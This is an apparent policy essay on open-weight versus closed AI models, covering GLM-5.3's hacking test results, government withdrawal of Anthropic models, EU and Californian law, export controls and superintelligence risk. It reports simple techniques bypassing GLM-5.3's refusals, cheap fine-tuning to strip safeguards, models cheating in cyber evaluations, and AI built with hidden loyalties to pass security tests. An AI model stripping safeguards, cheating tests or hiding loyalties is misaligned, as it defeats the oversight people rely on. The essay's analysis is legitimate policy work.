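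Several things can shorten the warning, including distillation from closed models and further training of existing ones. GLM-5.3 came out about two months after GLM-5.2 and has the same base model. noze's *GLM-5.3* quotes Z.ai as saying that "scaling post-training is all we did". A developer that doesn't need to train a new base model can catch up quickly. This is also a reason not to treat tests of a published model as a permanent limit on what it can do.

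Published fixes can help attackers. Firefox's developers work in public, so the code that repairs a flaw is visible before users receive the update. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each, and that the victim only had to click once. For flaws like these, defenders may have only days before an attack, regardless of the gap between open and closed models.

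In June, holding back closed models such as Mythos still delayed the spread of the strongest hacking capabilities, but it would not do so for much longer. CAISI found GLM-5.2, the best open model for hacking that month, "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". When the intelligence allies known as the Five Eyes warned that month that AI was accelerating cyber threats, Uren (2026) argued in the legal publication Lawfare that progress in open models made the debate over Mythos moot, but that conclusion was premature.

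### GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The company had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai gave selected security partners early access and held back the weights for safety work. noze records that it published the weights on 25 August, three days ahead of its own deadline, so the partners had eleven days before the public release.

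Z.ai presented the release as a challenge to Anthropic's handling of Mythos. According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, it argued that small security teams and the volunteers who maintain open-source software also need advanced tools and should not have to rely on a few closed companies. This is a fair complaint about any programme that chooses which defenders to help. Z.ai also said it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Those systems protect Z.ai's own service, but people who download the weights can leave them out.

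In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published on 29 September, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that the model could build complete cyberattacks on its own and that Z.ai had released it without meaningful safeguards. Simple techniques got past its refusals 64 to 100 percent of the time in simulated tests, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

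Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, reports the main scores. One test asked models to build attacks from known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, which runs programs on web pages. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On 100 harder tasks, which required taking full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 percent and Mythos Preview in 6 percent. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had scored zero. One researcher also had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. It found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

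The figures in the first comparison are 12.2 percent and 13.7 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. This supports Anthropic's view that GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview on this task, less than five months after the closed model appeared. The second comparison shows that GLM-5.3 can sometimes do something its predecessor could not, but there were too few successes to estimate reliably how often.

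Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in these conclusions, because its closed models compete with the cheaper GLM-5.3 and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The report also supported its decision to restrict Mythos. But other testers broadly agree about the model's abilities. Fasano and colleagues cite CAISI's finding, published on 17 September, that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular saw GLM-5.3 complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model. CAISI is not a neutral judge either, because it belongs to a government that sees China as its main rival in AI. But Epoch AI's index also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open models.

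Stronger refusals would have stopped casual misuse, and Z.ai can fairly be criticised for not providing them. They would have done much less against a determined attacker, who could remove them with further training. Vonk puts the cost of doing this to GLM-5.3 at about $1,200. So the test mostly shows that Z.ai took less care than Anthropic. It doesn't show how much safer a careful developer could make a model with published weights.

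### The marginal risk of GLM-5.3

What a model can do is a separate question from whether its release made the world more dangerous. To assess the danger added by a release, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a six-step framework in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024): identify the threat, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, look for evidence that the model adds to the risk, ask how easily people can defend against the added risk, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. They found that earlier studies of open models usually skipped some of these steps.

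For GLM-5.3, a plausible threat is a moderately skilled criminal group that uses the model to attack organisations slow to update their software. Before August 2026, such groups already had ordinary hacking tools and whatever they could get from closed models, and they could download GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. A joint assessment by CAISI and AISI placed Kimi K3 behind the leading American closed models, but CAISI had found it better than GLM-5.2 at building exploits. Comparing GLM-5.3 only with GLM-5.2 therefore overstates what the new release added.

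The existing defences were software updates, security monitoring and the fixes from Project Glasswing. They protect a large bank better than a small clinic, and the group in this example would target the clinic.

Tests give fairly strong evidence that GLM-5.3 adds to the risk, because it did things in them that no earlier open model had done. The evidence from real-world use is weak. On 6 October, more than a month after the model's release, Nathan Lambert observed that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to it. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

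It does weaken the case for an immediate ban. But six weeks is a short time, victims rarely learn which model an attacker used, and no developer has logs that would identify it. In late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop. Some ran cheap open models and others used illicitly resold access to closed ones, so the rise is evidence against both kinds of release, and it does not show how much GLM-5.3 contributed.

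Fasano and colleagues accept that defenders can use GLM-5.3 too, and Hugging Face's security staff had already relied on GLM-5.2 in July. How far this offsets the danger depends mainly on how fast an organisation can install a fix once someone has found the flaw. A browser company can update most of its users in days, but a clinic with old equipment may need months, and an attacker has to find only one unfixed flaw.

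All of this assumes that test results carry over to real networks. Most of the tests had no defenders trying to stop the model, so the results overstate its abilities. Models can also cheat, and AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. But an attacker might fine-tune GLM-5.3 to do better than it did in any test. On balance, the release probably raised the risk for organisations that are slow to update, but nobody has shown by how much.

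The method has a weakness when developers apply it to successive releases, because each published model becomes part of the existing risk against which people judge the next. If ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 10 percent, each increase looks modest, but together they multiply the risk by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models, and those companies could later compare their models with gpt-oss. To avoid this problem, a developer would also have to compare its model with a fixed starting point.

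### Safeguards that are harder to remove

If users can train a refusal away, developers can try for a more lasting protection by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing text related to biological threats and training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on what was left. The models knew much less about the subject than unfiltered ones but were about as good at unrelated tasks. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the missing material, as an attacker might. The protection held through up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as earlier methods had withstood.

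Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, note that the filtering also took less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model, although it removed many harmless documents too. But the filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone gave it, for instance through a search tool. The filtered model was also far smaller than GLM-5.3, whose base model has about 700 billion parameters according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Larger models learn more from fewer examples, so they may need stricter filtering.

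Results elsewhere are mixed. Wallace and colleagues found that one version of filtering did not work on gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that filtering works best when developers remove a whole field of science, and works poorly against narrow topics or general tendencies such as a willingness to answer harmful requests. Other researchers train models to resist later tampering, but Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard. The realistic aim is to make removing safeguards slow and expensive. That would still help a good deal, because far fewer attackers have specialists and a large budget than have $1,200.

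Filtering helps least with hacking, where open models have come closest to a dangerous level. A model can write good software without detailed knowledge of pathogens. It is much harder to remove its knowledge of how to attack software without also removing what it needs to find and repair flaws, which is what the defenders who want open models want them for.

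## What governments can require of closed and open developers

Filtering and other safeguards protect the public only if developers use them, and not all do. A government can require them, but it needs someone to give the order to. One argument for leaving advanced AI with a few closed developers is that they are easy to regulate. An official worried about a closed model knows which company to contact, and that company can still correct or withdraw the model. A dozen inspectors could get to know three or four such companies well, but not thousands of people running their own copies of an open model.

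Critics answer that when there are only a few large companies, they can more easily capture their regulator, as LeCun alleged in 2023, because officials depend on them for advice. They also argue that a government can more easily use its power over these companies for its own ends, such as rewarding allies or controlling a model's output, because each company has a lot to lose by displeasing officials.

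### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's two most advanced models. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

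The two sides disagreed about the reason. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make the model usable as a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It said the technique was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which had little obvious reason to exaggerate because it is a large investor in Anthropic.

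Two weeks later the department let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back the next day, according to Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

The government used a single letter to remove a product with hundreds of millions of users in one evening, which is strong evidence that a government can control a closed developer. It could not have removed the open model GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released the same month, in this way.

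The episode is also good evidence that closed developers are easy to commandeer. The department had published no standard for how dangerous a model must be before it must be withdrawn, and reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. The administration was also already in conflict with Anthropic. The Defense Department had tried to brand the company a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, and Pete Hegseth, who ran that department, publicly celebrated the new order. This does not prove that the motive was revenge. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a severe critique from a left-leaning policy institute, allows that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But outsiders had no way to check, which makes such a power easy to abuse.

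The order is less useful as evidence about regulatory capture. A company that had captured its regulator would be unlikely to lose its best products for 19 days. But its competitors gained from its absence, so selective enforcement can distort a market as much as rules that companies write for themselves.

Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* argues that the order strengthened other governments' wish for AI that Washington cannot switch off. Uren makes the same point in Lawfare, adding that the most available alternatives are Chinese and open. Governments can easily control closed models, but using that control may weaken it, because each use gives foreign users a reason to move to models that nobody can withdraw.

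### Testing before release

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directed several agencies to develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and to set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross the threshold and become "covered frontier models". The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together.

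Officials were to design this scheme as a "voluntary framework". Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing of new models. An essay in Just Security, a legal publication, points out that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement unless an existing or new statute authorised it.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues that the government created one anyway. He made the case in an article for the center and again in October in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions*, so the two pieces are not independent support for the claim. His best evidence is what OpenAI did after seeing Anthropic lose its models. On 26 June OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials, and said the government had asked for this. Altman called it "bad news" and said the company had planned an open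 launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad release.

The sequence looks like licensing because OpenAI showed its product to the government, waited, and released it once officials agreed. OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just seen what might happen if it did. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that Dean Ball, who once advised the Trump administration on AI, used the phrase "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime" about a White House request that Anthropic could in theory have ignored.

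In practice, AI licensing lacks the usual protections for applicants. A company that needs a building permit can read the building code, learn why an inspector refused the permit, and appeal. Officials finished the AI framework in early August but did not publish it, and The Information reported in November that they were still refusing to release information about it. Conner warns that a government could secretly name one political party as a trusted partner and not the other, or delay one company's model while approving a rival's, though he has no evidence that this has happened. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that June's order was arbitrary and came only after customers had started to depend on the models.

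This arrangement applies mainly to closed American developers. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework does not restrict open models after their release. The framework also depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the government, and a source told Axios that China has no such concern. It therefore constrains the developers that already cooperate, while the makers of Qwen and Kimi can ignore it. Kyle Chan of Brookings took this as a sign that the administration feared a closed oligopoly more than Chinese competition.

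### European and Californian law

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes between ordinary general-purpose models and those that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. For a language model, a common estimate of that number is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training text. Meta's Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

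6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is almost four times the threshold, and the fact that anyone could download Llama 3.1 makes no difference.

Below the threshold, developers of free and open-source models do not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on their models, and those outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. Open developers must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. The exemptions apply only if the developer publishes the weights and information about the model's design and use, and the licence lets people use, modify and share the model freely. The European Commission's guidelines rule out licences that restrict use above a certain number of users, so Llama's licences do not qualify. Muse Spark Open's probably does not either, because larger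 hosts need Meta's agreement. Muse Glimmer's Apache licence should qualify.

The exemption does not apply above the threshold, where open and closed developers alike must test their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. A developer can try to persuade the Commission that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add smaller models to the list.

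California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. By the same estimate, Llama 3.1 would not qualify. The law does not exempt open-weight models. Every developer of a covered model must publish a report when releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

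| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Relief for open models | Only if they pose no systemic risk | None |
| Main demand | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Disclose safety practices and incidents |
| Power to withdraw a model | The Commission can require it | None |
| Largest penalty | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

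Both laws use computing power as their measure because a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model, but it is an imperfect guide to danger. DeepSeek trained the base model of R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens and used about 37 billion parameters to process each one, which gives roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold. Yet R1 was only about four months behind the best closed models when it came out. Such a model would escape the stricter rules unless the Commission designated it individually.

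The AI Act also leaves a gap around fine-tuning. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For Llama 3.1, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Someone who spends $1,200 removing a model's safeguards would use far less. Criminal law still applies to what that person does with the modified model, but duties under the AI Act remain mainly with the original developer, who cannot undo the change.

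The law can require open developers to test their models and explain the results as thoroughly as closed developers do, because those duties apply before release. Duties that apply after release have much less effect. The EU can require a company to withdraw an open model, but that would mainly mean removing the official download. Under the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, developers are therefore not expected to secure a model's weights once they have published them.

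### Whether a government can stop publication

In the United States, the obvious tool is export control, which requires a licence to send sensitive technology abroad. It applies more easily to model weights than to the use of a closed model, as the legal argument over June's order showed.

American export rules treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a foreigner's question with an AI model is probably not a release, because the user never sees the weights or source code. The government has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Officials might reply that users can distil a model by collecting its answers. But people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, and sharing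 that program with a foreigner inside the country does not count as an export under the rules. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, a week before the department lifted the controls.

Sending weights is much more like an export, since the recipient has the whole model. In January 2025 a Biden administration rule added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May. Even the Biden rule exempted published weights, in line with a long-standing exception for software and technology already public. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares the result to guarding a factory "while the blueprints are posted online".

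A ban would therefore have to prevent publication. At the size given earlier for Kimi K3, someone with a one-gigabit connection could download the whole model in about three hours, so an order that arrived the next day would be too late. Congress would have to require developers to get permission before publishing models above some threshold, which raises a free speech question.

In 2000 a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley*, a case about encryption software, that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are different because they work mainly as instructions for machines. People do not read weights to learn what their author thinks. An essay in Lawfare replies that language models are models of human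 expression and have a strong claim to count as "pure speech". A court that accepted this would uphold a restriction only if it served a compelling purpose and went no further than necessary.

Rozenshtein has the better argument about what weights do, but the courts have not settled the matter. Just Security's *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (2026) argues that the Supreme Court's existing rulings leave only a narrow path to regulation. Lawfare's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* suggests building speech protections into any licensing scheme, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that licensed films, offers a model. The Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly, go to court themselves and prove their case there. A licensing law for weights could copy those rules, which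 would also have prevented Anthropic from being given an order without stated reasons.

### When the developer is abroad

An American ban on releasing open models would bind Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, but not Moonshot or Z.ai. Since the strongest open models are mostly Chinese, the ban would leave most of them online and remove the American alternatives.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. For models trained in China, the American government can act on chips and on the companies that host or use the models in the United States. Axios reports that in 2025 the administration considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department also considered putting Chinese developers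 on the Entity List, which would effectively block unlicensed American access.

Rules for hosts would affect a lot of ordinary use, since few organisations can run a model the size of Kimi K3 themselves. They would do little to stop a criminal with a private copy or a host in another country. They might also hurt defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in July and would have been worse off without it. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, as saying that losing the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

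The EU's law covers any developer that offers a model on the European market, wherever it is based. If a foreign developer clearly excludes that market, the Commission's guidelines pass its duties to whoever builds the model into a product and sells it there. This gives regulators somebody to hold responsible, but a small European software company may know very little about how a foreign laboratory trained the model.

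Only the government of the country where a developer works can reliably stop it from publishing its models. American officials would therefore need the Chinese government to restrict Chinese companies. The export rules that China proposed in October, for its own reasons, might do this.

### The lobbying of 2026

In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, although the United States had no detailed standards for either. Supporters of open weights feared a crackdown. On 24 July, twenty-five companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral and Mozilla, opposed one in a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026).

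The signatories admitted that developers cannot control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar strength. They said that closed models, too, can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They asked for cheaper access to computing power, no "premature restrictions", and laws that distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying.

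Many of the signatories stood to gain from selling chips or services to people who run open models, as did IBM and other members of the AI Alliance in 2023. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that would otherwise pay closed developers. Constantin (2026) observed in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that the three biggest companies missing from the list, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would gain most from a crackdown. Google and OpenAI signed an industry letter supporting open weights that same month, however, so absence from the list does not show that all three wanted a crackdown.

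Two days before the letter, Axios had described OpenAI and Anthropic as united in warning Washington about powerful open models. Amodei made the familiar argument that a developer cannot revoke access to an open model or update its safeguards after release. Sacks replied that the resulting rules could amount to regulatory capture. But the two companies disagreed about how much regulation they wanted for themselves. In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a bill that required independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general sue. OpenAI endorsed a version without either provision. A company that wanted only to burden its competitors could have backed the weaker bill, so Anthropic's choice is modest evidence that its concern is sincere.

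Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September after AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He proposed three steps to slow AI's improvement. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators employee-like access, similar to what some bank supervisors have at banks. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called for legislation on risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and "speed limits" on AI that improves itself.

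Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow and was about to sell shares. A shared limit on the pace of development would tend to preserve the leader's position. The proposal for outside evaluators is less vulnerable to this objection, because Anthropic would face as much scrutiny as any other developer. Evaluators could also examine an open developer's model before its release, though the cost would be harder for a start-up to bear.

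In the second step, competitors that agree to slow down may break antitrust law, so they want Congress to protect them. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, by three authors at the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes that companies accepting an antitrust safe harbour, a legal protection for working together on security, should have to publish the weights of capable models in return. They would do so on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

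The safe harbour bargain is the most promising attempt to combine the two approaches, because it would give outsiders a claim on future models that doesn't depend on one executive's goodwill. It would also require the safety decision to be made before publication, when it can still have an effect. Its success would depend heavily on how "capable" is defined, since companies would be tempted to publish models that few people want. A company could also turn down the safe harbour and keep everything closed, and Chinese developers would not be covered.

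On 16 October, Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

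In June, days before the Commerce Department's letter, Amodei argued in an essay that Rozenshtein quotes that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors found to present "unacceptable risks". "Imminent" catastrophe is a much higher bar. Anthropic had good reason after June to want a judge between itself and the Commerce Department, but it could have kept the judge and still let the government act on a serious risk that was not yet imminent.

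Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar took a different approach with a bill to ban superintelligence. They have no model to sell, but they do answer to voters, and Conner describes voters' growing distrust of AI. The ban would apply equally to open and closed developers, and if it took effect before training was complete, officials would not have to recall released weights. To enforce it, they would have to recognise a forbidden project while it was under way, inside companies whose unreleased models they may never have seen.

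## Whether superintelligence is safer with one holder, a few or many

If Sanders and Casar's ban fails and someone builds superintelligence, some person or organisation will be able to run it without asking anyone's permission, at least at first. This section calls anyone in that position a holder. Superintelligence is the hardest case for the fourth premise of the argument for openness, that widely spread capability is better governed than capability a few companies hold. People can usually recover from a mistake with the models of 2026, whether they publish too much or too little. They might not recover from a mistake with superintelligence, and even Zuckerberg has written that Meta would have to be careful about publishing it.

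### Bostrom's analysis

In his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how openness would affect two problems. The control problem is how to build AI that does what its designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that the people it empowers use it for the common good. By openness he mainly meant publishing source code and research ideas promptly, since few people then thought of openness as sharing model weights.

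Bostrom worried mainly about the race between developers. If everyone can use the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them end up close to the front. He imagined a leader that needs six more months to make a finished system controllable. A developer with a year's lead can take those months, but one with a month's lead would lose first place to somebody less careful. The more competitors near the front, the more likely one of them is to go ahead without safeguards. A close race also rules out safety measures that reduce performance. If a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer far ahead can use it and stay in front.

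On the other side, openness makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits. Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI, saying in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". Bostrom accepted the point but described an exception. Suppose an advanced AI needs five key ideas, and a lone researcher has a 10 percent chance of finding each one in a given period. A team of ten has about a 65 percent chance of finding each. If everyone works in secret and must find all five, the team is more than 11,000 times (6.5⁵) as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If four of the ideas are already public, the team is only 6.5 times as likely to succeed. Openness could therefore help a very small group to win when computing power is plentiful and one idea is missing.

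Openness also makes a singleton less likely. Bostrom used this term for a world with one coordinated decision-making body at the highest level, which could be a dictatorship or a federation that answers to everyone. He thought the lack of a singleton might be catastrophic, because nobody could stop every country and company from using a technology that destroys more easily than it protects.

He tentatively concluded that a closer race would, on balance, increase the risk of human extinction. But he thought outsiders might help more with safety than with capability, because developers soon find out if they have overrated a system's abilities but may not find out if they have overrated its safety. He therefore leaned towards openness about safety methods, goals and plans, which gives competitors little help in catching up.

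The close race that Bostrom feared has arrived, but open release is not its main cause. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are competing closely, and their closed models are still ahead of the best open ones. Bostrom also described computing power as fairly widely distributed, but few organisations can now afford to train a frontier model. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, summer 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander explains that he opposed OpenAI's early plan to be open because he expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak. Anyone with a copy could then have become a frontier developer. He writes that, as things turned out, people can use an open model but not improve on it. That goes slightly too far, since further training alone turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3, but training on that scale takes computing power that most users lack.

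### The arithmetic of several holders

Suppose, for illustration, that each holder of superintelligence has an independent 1 percent chance per year of causing a global catastrophe. The chance that none of n holders causes one in a given year is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Holders | Chance of catastrophe in one year | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | about 10% |
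| 3 | about 3% | about 26% |
| 100 | about 63% | more than 99.9% |

On these numbers, wide distribution looks reckless, and even a single holder is dangerous if the risk persists for a long time. But the result depends on several assumptions.

Failures may not be independent. If half of each holder's risk comes from a design flaw they all share and half from its own mistakes, the yearly risk with a hundred holders falls from 63 to about 40 percent. If all the risk came from the shared flaw, it would be 1 percent. Bostrom expected openness to make designs more alike, because laboratories would build on the same code, and most adapted open models in early 2026 derived from Qwen. But a shared flaw may also make every system fail at once, leaving no working system to deal with the rest.

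The model also assumes that one failure is enough to cause disaster and that nobody can contain it. If other holders instead stop a share c of all failures, the yearly risk with n holders is roughly n × 1% × (1 − c), as long as the result is small. To bring that risk back to the 1 percent of a single uncontained holder, c must equal 1 − 1/n. Three holders would have to stop two-thirds of failures, and a hundred would have to stop 99 percent. LeCun's hope that good AI will restrain bad AI therefore becomes harder to fulfil as the number of holders grows.

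Holders also won't all have the same 1 percent risk. A large group probably includes someone careless, and competition may make the careful ones hurry. Amodei rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the chance depends on how developers train and test their systems and whether they hold them back when something looks wrong. He is right that the chance is not fixed. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. A holder without competitors would have more time to be careful, but nobody could stop it from abusing its position.

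### The danger of a single holder

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined that danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. People who seize power have always needed help from soldiers, officials and technicians, many of whom could refuse. If AI can do their work, a very small group, or even one person, might seize power without them, including in an established democracy.

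Davidson and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A head of government could replace staff and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. The leader of an AI project could build hidden loyalties into its models, so that military robots pass their security tests and later take part in a coup. Or a few senior people could keep the AI systems best at hacking, weapons design, strategy and persuasion for themselves, and use them to gain power until nobody could resist them.

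No such coup has happened, and the argument depends on abilities that AI does not yet have. But the OpenAI crisis offers it some indirect support, because the staff's threat to leave would have mattered little at a company whose AI did most of the research. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, emphasises that both OpenAI and Anthropic intend to automate as much of their research as they can, and she expects human oversight to shrink as they do. Automation would weaken employees' check on both a reckless board and a power-hungry chief executive.

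Adding this danger to the model changes the result. Suppose a sole holder has a 5 percent yearly chance of seizing power as well as the 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that with three holders the chance that any of them seizes power falls to 1 percent. The total yearly risk is then about 6 percent for one holder, 4 percent for three and still at least 63 percent for a hundred, so a few holders are safest. But if the sole holder's chance of seizing power were only 1 percent, its total would be about 2 percent, and one holder would be safer than three. The case for a few holders therefore depends on how likely a sole holder is to seize power, which nobody can yet measure.

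Publishing a model's weights reduces this danger less than Musk implies. It stops anyone from keeping that model's abilities to themselves, but a coup would more probably rely on a stronger model that the company had not released. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing models for secret loyalties, giving several institutions access to the strongest systems, and having governments buy AI for critical uses from more than one supplier, all of which can be done without publishing weights.

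### When a balance of power protects

A balance of power works best when defending is easier than attacking, or when the victim can identify and punish the attacker. States can often identify and punish one another, but this is much harder to do to an anonymous criminal, or to an AI that has escaped its owner's control and has no country to retaliate against.

Bostrom used a biological example to illustrate how a balance of power could fail. In his example, engineering an organism that devastates the natural environment becomes cheap, while protecting against it remains ruinously expensive. If many independent people can make the organism, somebody will eventually release it, perhaps by accident or as part of a blackmail attempt. Giving everybody equally good AI would not help, because defending would still be harder than attacking.

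Software is more favourable to defenders, since they can copy a fix to every machine almost for free. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and a model can find 90 of them. If the program's maintainers run the model first and users install the fixes, an attacker with the same model finds little or nothing new. If the attacker runs it first, they can exploit any of the 90. The programmer who blogs as antirez argues that restricting access gives attackers this lead, because determined attackers will get strong models anyway, while maintainers outside the companies' security programmes will miss flaws they could have found. This is a good argument for giving maintainers early access, but a weaker one for releasing the model to everyone at once, since attackers could then start at the same time as maintainers.

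A lead for closed models could provide that early access. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander puts the lead at about six months and treats it as warning time, provided the closed models are under control. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute estimate for hacking that is consistent with that figure. But Alexander thinks nobody yet knows how to align AI, so his condition does not currently hold.

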